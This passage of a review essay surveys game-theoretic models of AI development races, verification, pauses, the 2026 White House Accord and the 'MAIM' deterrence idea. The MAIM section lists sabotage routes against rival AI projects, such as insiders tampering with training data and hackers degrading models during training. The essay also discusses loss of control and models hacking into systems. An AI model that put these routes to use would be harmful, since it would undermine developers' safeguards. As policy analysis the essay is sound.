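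The 2013 model gives a different result, with equally capable teams taking no precautions at all when information is public, because those teams can still get ahead by cutting safety. In Gan's ideal case, nothing a lab does puts it ahead, because its rivals get the benefit at the same moment. Partial openness could therefore do harm. If labs published old findings but kept their latest work private, they would end up closer together but could still get ahead of one another.

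Gan names three ways in which real publication falls short of the ideal:

- A delay gives the publishing lab a head start for as long as it lasts.
- Labs may keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again.
- Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which his model leaves out.

A delay to the leading lab matters more when a lead has a larger effect on who wins. With Gan's baseline numbers, a lab three months ahead of two level rivals has a 38 percent chance of winning the prize, and a three-month delay would lower that to 33 percent. If a three-month lead were enough to guarantee the win, the same delay would take the leader from certain victory to an even race.

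Foreign rivals are probably a bigger problem. If publication brings new developers to the frontier and they don't publish in return, the original labs are racing again. Gan's model also includes only the danger of losing control of AI, so it leaves out the danger that people will misuse the published findings. And a lab has little reason to publish first, since it would give away its lead and might get nothing back.

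Gan distinguishes publishing findings from monitoring how much computing power each lab uses for safety. Monitoring doesn't give rivals findings they can use, so labs still have the incentive to get ahead.

### Sharing in return for restraint

A leader could instead share only part of its technology, and only with a rival that agrees to stop racing. Stafford and Trager (2022) study such a pact between two states in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency.

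In their model, two states each decide in every period whether to pay for AI research. Research may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that hurts both states. At some unknown point, one more discovery will produce transformative AI, which ends the race and gives its owner a lasting advantage. Until then, every discovery brings ordinary economic and military benefits.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the last discovery, which produces transformative AI. If either state breaks the pact, both go back to racing permanently.

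The leader gains because it is certain to win. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research. Both gain from fewer accidents, since only one state is experimenting.

If the leader simply paid the laggard to stay out, the gap would grow with every discovery until the laggard was too far behind to threaten a race. The leader could then stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would start racing while it was still a threat, so the agreement could collapse before it began. Sharing technology avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough to punish a broken promise. Stafford and Trager find that payments can still work in some cases, for instance when discoveries are rare and the leader would go on paying for a long time.

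*The IAEA Solution* finds that when the stakes are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. In one of its examples, the pact works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind would rather try to win, and a leader three or more ahead isn't worried enough to share anything.

Lowering the stakes doesn't necessarily make the pact easier to reach. In the same example, if losing the race is only a quarter as bad, the leader won't share at any gap, because it no longer fears losing enough to offer the laggard a share for giving up. If the ordinary benefits of AI are small, a distant laggard gives up without being offered anything, but if they are very large, both states prefer to race whatever the gap.

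The pact needs some information, but it may survive even if one side can hide its work. Stafford and Trager consider a laggard that can do research in secret. It may still prefer to comply, because research costs money and an accident would expose the secret work. They also consider a leader that can hide its discoveries. The leader can promise to share something at fixed intervals, although a run of bad luck could leave it with nothing to share and end the agreement. Only one side can cheat unseen in each case, so neither case shows that the pact would survive if both could.

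This account of information differs from the one in the 2013 model because the states meet repeatedly and can use what they know about a rival to check whether it is keeping a promise. In the 2013 model, a team chooses its safety only once, so it can use that knowledge only to work out how to beat the rival. Stafford and Trager also argue that information does so much harm in the 2013 model because each team knows exactly what it must do to win, whereas nobody yet knows what it takes to build transformative AI.

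The pact suits a moderate winner-take-all prize better than an extreme one. In the model, the losing state permanently keeps the benefits of its existing technology. If the winner gained a decisive strategic advantage, it could take those benefits away, and a lagging state that expected this would have much less reason to accept certain defeat.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union had at first negotiated only a ban on spreading weapons. They added the promise of civilian technology after other countries, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, refused to accept the ban without something in return. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about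 40 have the ability to make them. The treaty is only part of the explanation, since security guarantees from allies also contributed.

A similar agreement on AI would have to separate the technology the leader shares from the technology the laggard gives up. That was difficult with nuclear power. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. It could be harder with AI, because a method that makes a system more useful in a hospital or a factory may also bring its user closer to transformative AI.

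## Can rivals who share the risk hold back on their own?

Stafford and Trager's pact works because the leader hands over technology. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two firms might hold back without payment or a treaty, because a disaster would end both businesses.

### A race against a safety threshold

In their model, each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. If a firm stays at full speed, its capability therefore eventually exceeds the threshold.

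Nobody is in danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard may grow as the firm gets further above it. Pausing doesn't end the danger at once, because the systems already in use remain unsafe until the threshold rises to their level.

There is no finishing line and no final prize. Profits flow in continuously, and a firm with capability *A* and a rival with capability *B* earns

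$$\exp(\alpha A - \beta B)$$

per unit of time. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance.

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 30 percent a year and β is 20 percent. The threshold rises at half of full speed, the firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year, and the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. If both keep to the threshold, profits grow by 5 percent. Racing together therefore adds five percentage points of growth, and the firms prefer it if the hazard is below 5 percent a year.

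A firm that slows down alone gives up more. It loses half of its own 30 percent growth, and its rival keeps taking business from it. It will accept that loss of 15 points only to avoid a hazard above 15 percent a year. In symbols, the two cutoffs are

$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \quad \text{and} \quad (1-g)\alpha$$

They divide the possible hazards into three regions. The table gives the value, in years of current profit, of each outcome to a firm that starts level with both its rival and the threshold.

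| Hazard above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 12.5 | 10 | Racing only |
| 10% a year | 6.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% a year | 4 | 10 | Pacing only |

When the hazard varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh instead use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

In the first row, the firms can't keep pacing forever because either can secure at least 12.5 by racing, whatever the other does. A hazard of 3 percent a year means a 26 percent chance of disaster within ten years. The firms accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about other people's losses would find it easier to pace.

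Better safety research can push the firms toward restraint or toward racing. If it makes the threshold rise at 0.8 of full speed instead of 0.5, firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth, and the cutoffs fall to 2 and 6 percent. A hazard of 10 percent is then enough to rule out racing. But if the research makes systems above the threshold less dangerous, it lowers the hazard and may move the firms into the region where they only race. This second effect resembles the risk compensation in Stafford and colleagues' model.

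### Waiting for a rival to catch up

Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level race until they reach the threshold and then move along it together. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to wait for it. While waiting, a leader on the threshold moves at the threshold's speed, and a leader above it pauses.

A leader can gain by letting its rival draw level, provided the rival then slows down too. Suppose the hazard is 10 percent and the leader has reached the threshold with a lead of one year's full-speed work. If both firms race, the leader's prospects are worth 6.7 years of its current profit. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, the follower catches up in two years. The leader's prospects are worth about 8.4 years of profit if the follower then slows to that speed too, and about 6.1 if the follower races on.

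So the leader slows down only if it expects the follower to stop at the threshold. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, slowing down against a rival that never stops is worth 0.340 to the leader, and racing is worth 0.345. That small loss is enough to keep the race going. In the highest region, the leader slows down even without the follower's cooperation. At a hazard of 20 percent, two safe years are worth the lost lead even if the follower then races on.

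Rivals find it harder to start holding back once AI has moved ahead of safety. With a 10 percent hazard, firms that are level with each other and above the threshold will pause if safety can catch up within about 3.2 years. If it would take longer, they keep racing, because pausing would mean giving up growth while still facing the hazard until safety caught up.

The firms can also use a threat. They might both pace until one of them races, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing together to racing together. The result holds for many kinds of profit function.

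But the arrangement that earns the firms the most may not be the safest. In some cases in the middle region, including the 10 percent example here, the firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than they would on the threshold. Each firm tolerates the other's turn because it expects to get its own.

### Hidden progress

So far each firm could see the other's capability at every moment. Real companies often keep their newest models private for a while, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. The rival learns about the model only at deployment, which is also when the model starts to earn profits and create risk.

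A firm can now race unseen until the lag ends. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close, since neither can go faster than full speed. This lead is larger when the lag is longer.

In the example above, pacing can survive a lag of up to 5.8 years if the hazard is 10 percent a year. At 6 percent the limit is one year, and at 5.2 percent it is about two and a half months. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. Above the upper cutoff of 15 percent, pacing can survive any lag, but racing by both firms is also an equilibrium, however long the lag.

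Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by placing an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, inside the company. As in Stafford and Trager's pact, this helps because firms can see whether a rival is keeping its side of the bargain.

The analysis assumes that an unreleased AI model creates no danger, which probably makes restraint look easier than it would be in a winner-take-all race. A real model could do harm while its developer was testing it or using it for research, so a firm that raced in secret could cause a disaster before anyone knew the pacing had ended.

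The other assumption is that there is no decisive prize for winning. The threat of future racing deters a firm because it has future profits to lose. If some level of capability gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a firm that reached that level unseen would have little to fear from its rival's response. Near that point, even a short delay before the rival noticed could break the arrangement, and firms that expected it to break might never hold back at all.

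### A moratorium game with a winner

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a game that has a winner. Two states want to build superintelligence, and each decides once whether to pause or race. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses takes full precautions. Pausing only delays superintelligence, because one of the two states still builds a safe one in the end.

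A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *w*, where *w* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs each state *C*, which can be much larger than 1. In the 2013 model's terms, enmity is *w*/(1 + *C*), so a worse catastrophe lowers it. If a state chooses safety *s* and its rival chooses *t*, the state expects

$$P(\text{win})\,[s-(1-s)C] + P(\text{lose})\,[t(1-w)-(1-t)C]$$

Suppose two rival states are level, and either would have a 0.9 chance of winning if it raced alone. At *w* = 1, the winner takes everything and a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each state. Racing alone is worth 0.765 − 0.135*C*, which is better only if *C* is below about 1.96. At *w* = 0.2, a joint pause is worth 0.9 and racing alone is worth 0.845 − 0.135*C*, so racing alone is never better, even if a catastrophe does no harm beyond the lost benefits. A state that loses the race still gets 0.8 if there is no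 catastrophe, so a better chance of winning isn't worth the added risk.

But both states racing may also be an equilibrium. A state that pauses while its rival races will lose nine times out of ten, so its pause lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 13.5 percent. At *w* = 1, the state would rather race unless *C* is above about 21.7.

| Winner's advantage | Only racing is stable | Either is stable | Only pausing is stable |
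|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 1 | *C* below 1.96 | *C* from 1.96 to 21.7 | *C* above 21.7 |
| *w* = 0.2 | Never | *C* below 3.5 | *C* above 3.5 |

Roussel and colleagues call these three situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. They match Fudenberg and Koh's three regions, even though one game has a single choice and a winner and the other has neither. In both games, one rival's restraint does little to reduce the danger if the other carries on, so a risk high enough to make joint restraint attractive may still be too low to make anyone stop alone.

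If one state is well ahead, a fourth situation can arise, called Subversion by Roussel and colleagues. Suppose *w* is 1, *C* is 2, and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. Under one of the paper's settings for luck, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the leader pauses. The laggard prefers to race, because racing is worth 0.21 to it and pausing 0.12. The leader still prefers to pause, which is worth 0.51, compared with 0.45 for racing. The leader is then careful and the laggard gambles, much as in Stafford and colleagues' model.

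The paper also finds that technological uncertainty favours a pause. It describes this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its formulas one state always succeeds. The uncertainty therefore works like low decisiveness. Winning depends more on luck, so racing does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

### Why a stable pause might never happen

Suppose *w* is 1 and *C* is 5, so that either outcome is stable. The payoffs, with state A's first, are:

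| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.575, 0.09 |
| **A races** | 0.09, −0.575 | −0.325, −0.325 |

Both states would much rather pause together than race together. But pausing is A's best choice only if it thinks B is more than 38 percent likely to pause. That threshold falls as the cost of a catastrophe rises, from 80 percent at *C* = 2.5 to about 5 percent at *C* = 15. A state that wants a joint pause and has no wish to cheat can therefore still race because it doubts that its rival will pause.

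The states may also disagree about the danger. If A thinks *C* is 5 but B thinks it is 1, B will race whatever A does. A's best reply is then to race as well, so one unconvinced government is enough to start the race. B might agree that *C* is 5 but think that racing carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 15 percent. If its chance of winning alone were still 0.9, it would prefer racing alone to a joint pause for any *C* below about 7.9. For both governments to hold back, each must fear a catastrophe and know that the other does too.

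Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite open letters by researchers, international summits, new government safety institutes, and polls, including one in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. This is fairly good evidence that governments take the subject more seriously than they did before 2023. It is weaker evidence of the cost that leaders in Washington and Beijing would each assign to a catastrophe when deciding whether to stop, which is the value that matters in the game. Most of the polls are single American surveys, and the paper leaves differing beliefs to future work. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until certain conditions are met.

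The paper also acknowledges that a moratorium could fail for lack of ways to check compliance. How good those checks need to be depends on the payoffs. When *C* is 5, neither state wants to cheat if its rival is pausing, so inspections mainly have to reassure each state that the other is pausing. When *w* and *C* are both 1, both states want to cheat. Inspectors then have to catch cheating early enough for the other state to respond, and the response has to hurt. Weak verification might be enough to reassure the states in the first case but not to deter cheating in the second.

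### One careful lab or a common rule

Even if rivals can't trust one another, a single developer might slow down to try to make the race safer. Gan calculates how much this would help in his model of three labs, where racing carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe and a common rule on research shares lowers it to 6 percent.

Suppose one lab alone adopts the common rule's pace and cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing power. Its two rivals also cut their shares, but only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, and that drop is 27 percent of what a rule binding all three labs would achieve. Most of the drop comes from the careful lab's own cut, since the risk would have been about 61 percent if the rivals had stayed at 50 percent.

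The rivals slow down because, with one competitor out of contention, each has nearly an even chance of winning the prize and so more to lose in a catastrophe. But if the prize were smaller relative to the labs' ordinary business, rivals would respond to a competitor's slight slowdown by speeding up.

Gan's formulas also give the payoffs for a lab that holds back alone and for one that breaks a shared rule. The unit of payoff is the value of the business that each lab keeps if there is no catastrophe.

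| Case | Catastrophe risk | Payoff of the lab that acts alone | Payoff of each other lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 75% | – | 0.48 |
| One slows down alone | 57% | 0.38 | 1.01 |
| All three follow the common rule | 6% | – | 1.59 |
| One breaks the rule and returns to 50% | 39% | 2.24 | 0.54 |

A common rule on pace more than triples each lab's expected payoff. But a lab that slows down alone loses about a fifth of its expected payoff, and most of the benefit goes to its rivals. A lab that breaks the rule gains at the others' expense, so Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would not hold.

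That conclusion depends on each lab choosing one research share for the whole takeoff. The 2.24 in the last row assumes that the other two labs never react. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react, and the prospect of a renewed race makes them hold back. Labs in the situation Gan models might also hold back if they noticed a breach within weeks, because they would lose a lot by going back to racing. This would be less likely if the breach stayed hidden until the prize was nearly won. Gan lists observable leads and strategies that change over time among the things that could alter his results.

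### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Some technology executives had been suggesting a slower pace for frontier AI. The signed text, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

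- Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also stop models from hacking or otherwise getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
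- An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The accord is voluntary, though its text allows for governments to write the four layers into law later. It doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

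On 4 October, Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December, officials met the accord's signatories to discuss putting it into practice. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim for a board committee to review compliance by that date.

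Neither the four layers nor these deadlines limit how fast a company develops AI. Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race in his model, because each lab still gains as much from getting ahead. The audits could still make AI safer by leading companies to do more safety work. But even if every lab spent 25 percent of its computing power on safety, as in the rule Gan tested, racing labs would run a 54 percent risk. Adding a common rule on research shares would cut the risk to about 4 percent. Gan adds that he can't judge from his model how well the monitoring would work.

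The accord also makes little use of the remedy that Fudenberg and Koh propose for hidden progress. An outside evaluator helps rivals pace themselves only if they learn what the evaluator finds. Under the accord, the auditor checks whether a company's controls are working and reports to that company's board. Gan notes that nothing requires the results to become public, so a competitor would learn little about how fast the company was moving.

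Writing the four layers into law would make them compulsory but would still let each company set its own pace. A common rule on pace would address that, but competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law, and even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. The US Department of Justice judges some joint ventures and standard-setting work case by case, and Gan thinks his model supports treating standards for pace and safety separately from agreements on prices or output. He doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

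## Would the first developer win everything, and do developers act as if it would?

Most race models take the winner's prize as given. Whether the first developer of a very powerful AI would win everything depends on what happens to its lead. The lead might grow until nobody could catch up, or rivals might first copy the technology, match it or destroy it.

### How a small lead could become decisive

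The main argument that the first developer would win everything is also the one behind a fast takeoff, that AI could speed up AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the pace of a human. Its owner makes 10,000 copies, which design the next generation of AI without human help. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

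Suppose two developers are three months apart, and each becomes ten times faster when it reaches this stage. When the second reaches it, the first has spent three months at the higher speed and is ahead by 30 months of progress at the old rate, although the second is still only three months behind on the calendar.

Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two levels of military advantage that a lead in AI might bring. At the first level, a state with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure could subdue most opponents, but a nuclear-armed rival could still retaliate. The second level, which they call a "strategic monopoly", is close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. It would require the state to defeat nuclear weapons too, perhaps by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down any missiles fired in reply.

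Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that states with superintelligence would have complete dominance over states without it. Katzke and Futerman quote him, along with Amodei's call for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman think the advantage would be decisive only if it arrived very suddenly and undermined nuclear deterrence. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up by running their own projects, or see that they were losing and intervene.

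### What could shrink the lead

A rival could steal the technology. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. A spy who copied a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) would have the finished product, but would still need enough computing power to run it on the same scale. Rendall and colleagues cite the AI policy researcher Helen Toner among those who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

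A rival could also make the same discoveries independently. Rendall and his co-authors expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. This would end a monopoly, but perhaps too late if the winner needed only a year to disarm everyone else. Theft is a bigger threat to a brief but large lead because it can happen at any time.

Slow deployment could give rivals more time. The political scientist James Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre argue that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. For example, a design for a perfect missile defence protects nobody until someone builds the interceptors. Fearon also argues that nuclear states could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

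Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh doubt that anyone can judge this. Drawing on their work, Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This comparison is a good reason not to be confident that deterrence would survive. It is a weaker answer to the point about production, because factories take time to build however clever the design.

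### Today's leads and the pace of research

Leads between developers are short at present. In an essay on 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This is one competitor's estimate, not a measurement, and Amodei was explaining how much a delay could hurt his own company. Still, it is hard to reconcile with any developer already being too far ahead to catch.

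These leads have stayed short while people did most of the research, and people spread knowledge by changing jobs and studying each other's products. If AI did most of the research, a lead of the same length would amount to more progress, and less of the knowledge behind it might reach competitors.

The newest evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that number very uncertain.

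The estimate also depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes other laboratories' models.

The size of a developer's lead depends heavily on whether its rivals are accelerating too. If Anthropic were three months ahead and moved at double speed for a year while a rival kept to the old pace, Anthropic's lead would grow to 15 months of progress at the old rate. If both doubled their speed, they would stay three months apart on the calendar, and the lead would equal six months of progress at the old rate. METR studied only Anthropic, so its report can't show whether rivals are also speeding up.

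Even a true doubling would fall well short of the tenfold speed-up in *Superintelligence Strategy*. People still direct the research at Anthropic and use AI mainly as an assistant. METR's measure covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and it might exaggerate improvement in other kinds of work. The earlier period might also have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

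METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about that. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. The trend looks too poorly measured to support a date, since estimates of the current speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions partly by arguing that the details might show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic evidently thinks rivals could imitate its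 methods if they knew them, and its lead, if it has one, depends partly on secrecy.

Comparisons of released models can also miss a lead. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models it had not released. Other companies may have done the same, so the public can't tell how far apart the companies are.

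### Sabotage by rivals

A state that couldn't catch up might try to stop the leader from finishing. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this threat already restrains the major powers, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other.

The proposed attacks start with spying. Insiders might then tamper with training data, or hackers might quietly degrade a model during training. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling system or the power plants that supply it. Missile strikes on the data centres would come later, followed by threats against other targets.

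A developer would find it hard to protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could push the cost of a project to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still compromise it, and rivals could attack it during construction.

The threat makes a bid for dominance less attractive because rivals might stop the project before it is completed. In the earlier example from Tan's model, the prize of 100 is worth 80 on average, because the AI may not be safe, and deploying it costs 10. If rivals could stop 90 percent of such projects, the average prize would fall to 8, which is less than the cost, and neither state would want to go first. If they could stop only 80 percent, it would be 16 and both would still try. The threat is less effective when the prize is larger. With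 a prize of 1,000, rivals would have to stop about 99 percent of projects to deter both states.

Sabotage might also do little to make the projects that escape it safer. Suppose every team in the 2013 model faces the same risk of an attack before it finishes. An attack would end the race, so a team's choice of safety level matters only if no attack comes, and the team chooses the same level it would without that risk. Real developers might even become less careful, because each month they spend on safety tests gives rivals another month to attack.

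Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would carry out the threat. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks would do enough damage. The two leading countries in AI are both nuclear powers, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see the other side's AI improving explosively.

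Another objection is that deterrence might not stay stable. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but they worry that AI could improve surveillance and cyber defence until covert sabotage stopped working. States could then threaten only missile strikes, which would be far more dangerous. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend precautions against escalation, such as having states agree in advance how they would respond to each kind of attack, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see into them.

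MAIM is also a theory about states. American companies a few months apart in AI development can't bomb one another, so MAIM doesn't reduce the prize for beating the others unless a foreign government threatens them all.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race for superintelligence is self-defeating, because China would have a strong motive to attack an American project if it expected the project to leave it defenceless.

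They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no rival to beat.
- The United States might hide its project. But the project's data centres, energy use and supply chains would probably give it away.
- China might think it could win. But then the race would be very close, and the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

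Tight security doesn't solve the problem. The United States gains little by paying to develop the technology first if China can steal it, but preventing theft makes an attack more tempting.

If the first developer would gain a decisive advantage, loss of control is also more likely. To dominate every rival, its AI would have to outclass all other advanced AI systems as well as existing armies. That suggests very rapid progress, which would leave little time to work out how to control the AI. If people did keep control, the few who held it could seize power at home.

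Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table matches this description only if the second player's payoff comes first.) With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. They argue that inspections could therefore work even if they were far from perfect.

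An example elsewhere in the same paper is much less encouraging. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. Given the 10 percent risk, it would wait only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China wouldn't build it.

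Their other arguments imply that 10 percent is too low, because it leaves out war and tyranny. Suppose these added an independent 30 percent chance of an equally bad outcome. The total would be 37 percent, and the United States would wait if China were less than 37 percent likely to go ahead. How much the United States must trust China in order to wait therefore depends on how large these dangers are, which the paper doesn't estimate.

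Aschenbrenner argues that racing makes sense because a leader who is well ahead can give up part of the lead to do more work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China wouldn't attack first and that the United States would use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. Aschenbrenner's plan is sound in the 2013 model, where a bigger lead increases safety, but that model doesn't include sabotage or war.

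Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Katzke and Futerman that a crash programme would provoke China. But they think a voluntary halt would fail too, because armies want the capabilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of secret work. They rely on the threat of force to hold states back. Katzke and Futerman think that leaders' understanding of the danger of war might be enough to do this, so the two groups disagree mostly about how much states need to see of each other's work.

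Katzke and Futerman assume that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from ordinary AI development. METR's findings make this less certain. The acceleration METR measured is happening inside a company that sells AI to the public, and much of it comes from researchers using AI as an assistant, so a superintelligence project might look a lot like a successful software business. Katzke and Futerman also concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make such a project harder to detect.

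### When belief in the prize is enough

A race can start even if the winner wouldn't take everything, because developers act on what they believe. In the 2013 model, the two uninformed teams with μ = 1 choose full safety if they know that the loser will keep half the prize. If both wrongly believe that the winner takes everything, they run a 50 percent risk of disaster.

American politicians and executives often describe AI as a winner-take-all race. Rendall and his co-authors quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI first. The AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Some of them probably believe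 it, but others may be exaggerating the threat, and much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with an interest in lighter regulation.

The two governments' behaviour gives this view some support. Rendall and colleagues find neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. China doesn't appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which would make little sense in a race for world domination. But a secret Chinese programme would look much the same from outside, so the evidence about China's plans is weaker than the evidence about American policy.

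The story could still be self-fulfilling. If Chinese leaders believe that the United States is racing for a decisive advantage, they may feel they have to race too, and American officials could then cite China's response as proof that they had been right.

### What the laboratories have done

Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 fits the race models well. Under the policy, a decision to pause depends on the company's lead. In the 2013 model, too, the size of the leader's lead limits how cautious it can be.

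Events later in the year fit the winner-take-all assumption less easily. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

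Eleven months earlier, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) had stated that in AI development "voluntary pauses fail to materialize". In Dasdan's analysis, each developer does better by continuing, whatever the others do. The pauses of 2026 count against the strong form of that claim, but they were partial. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

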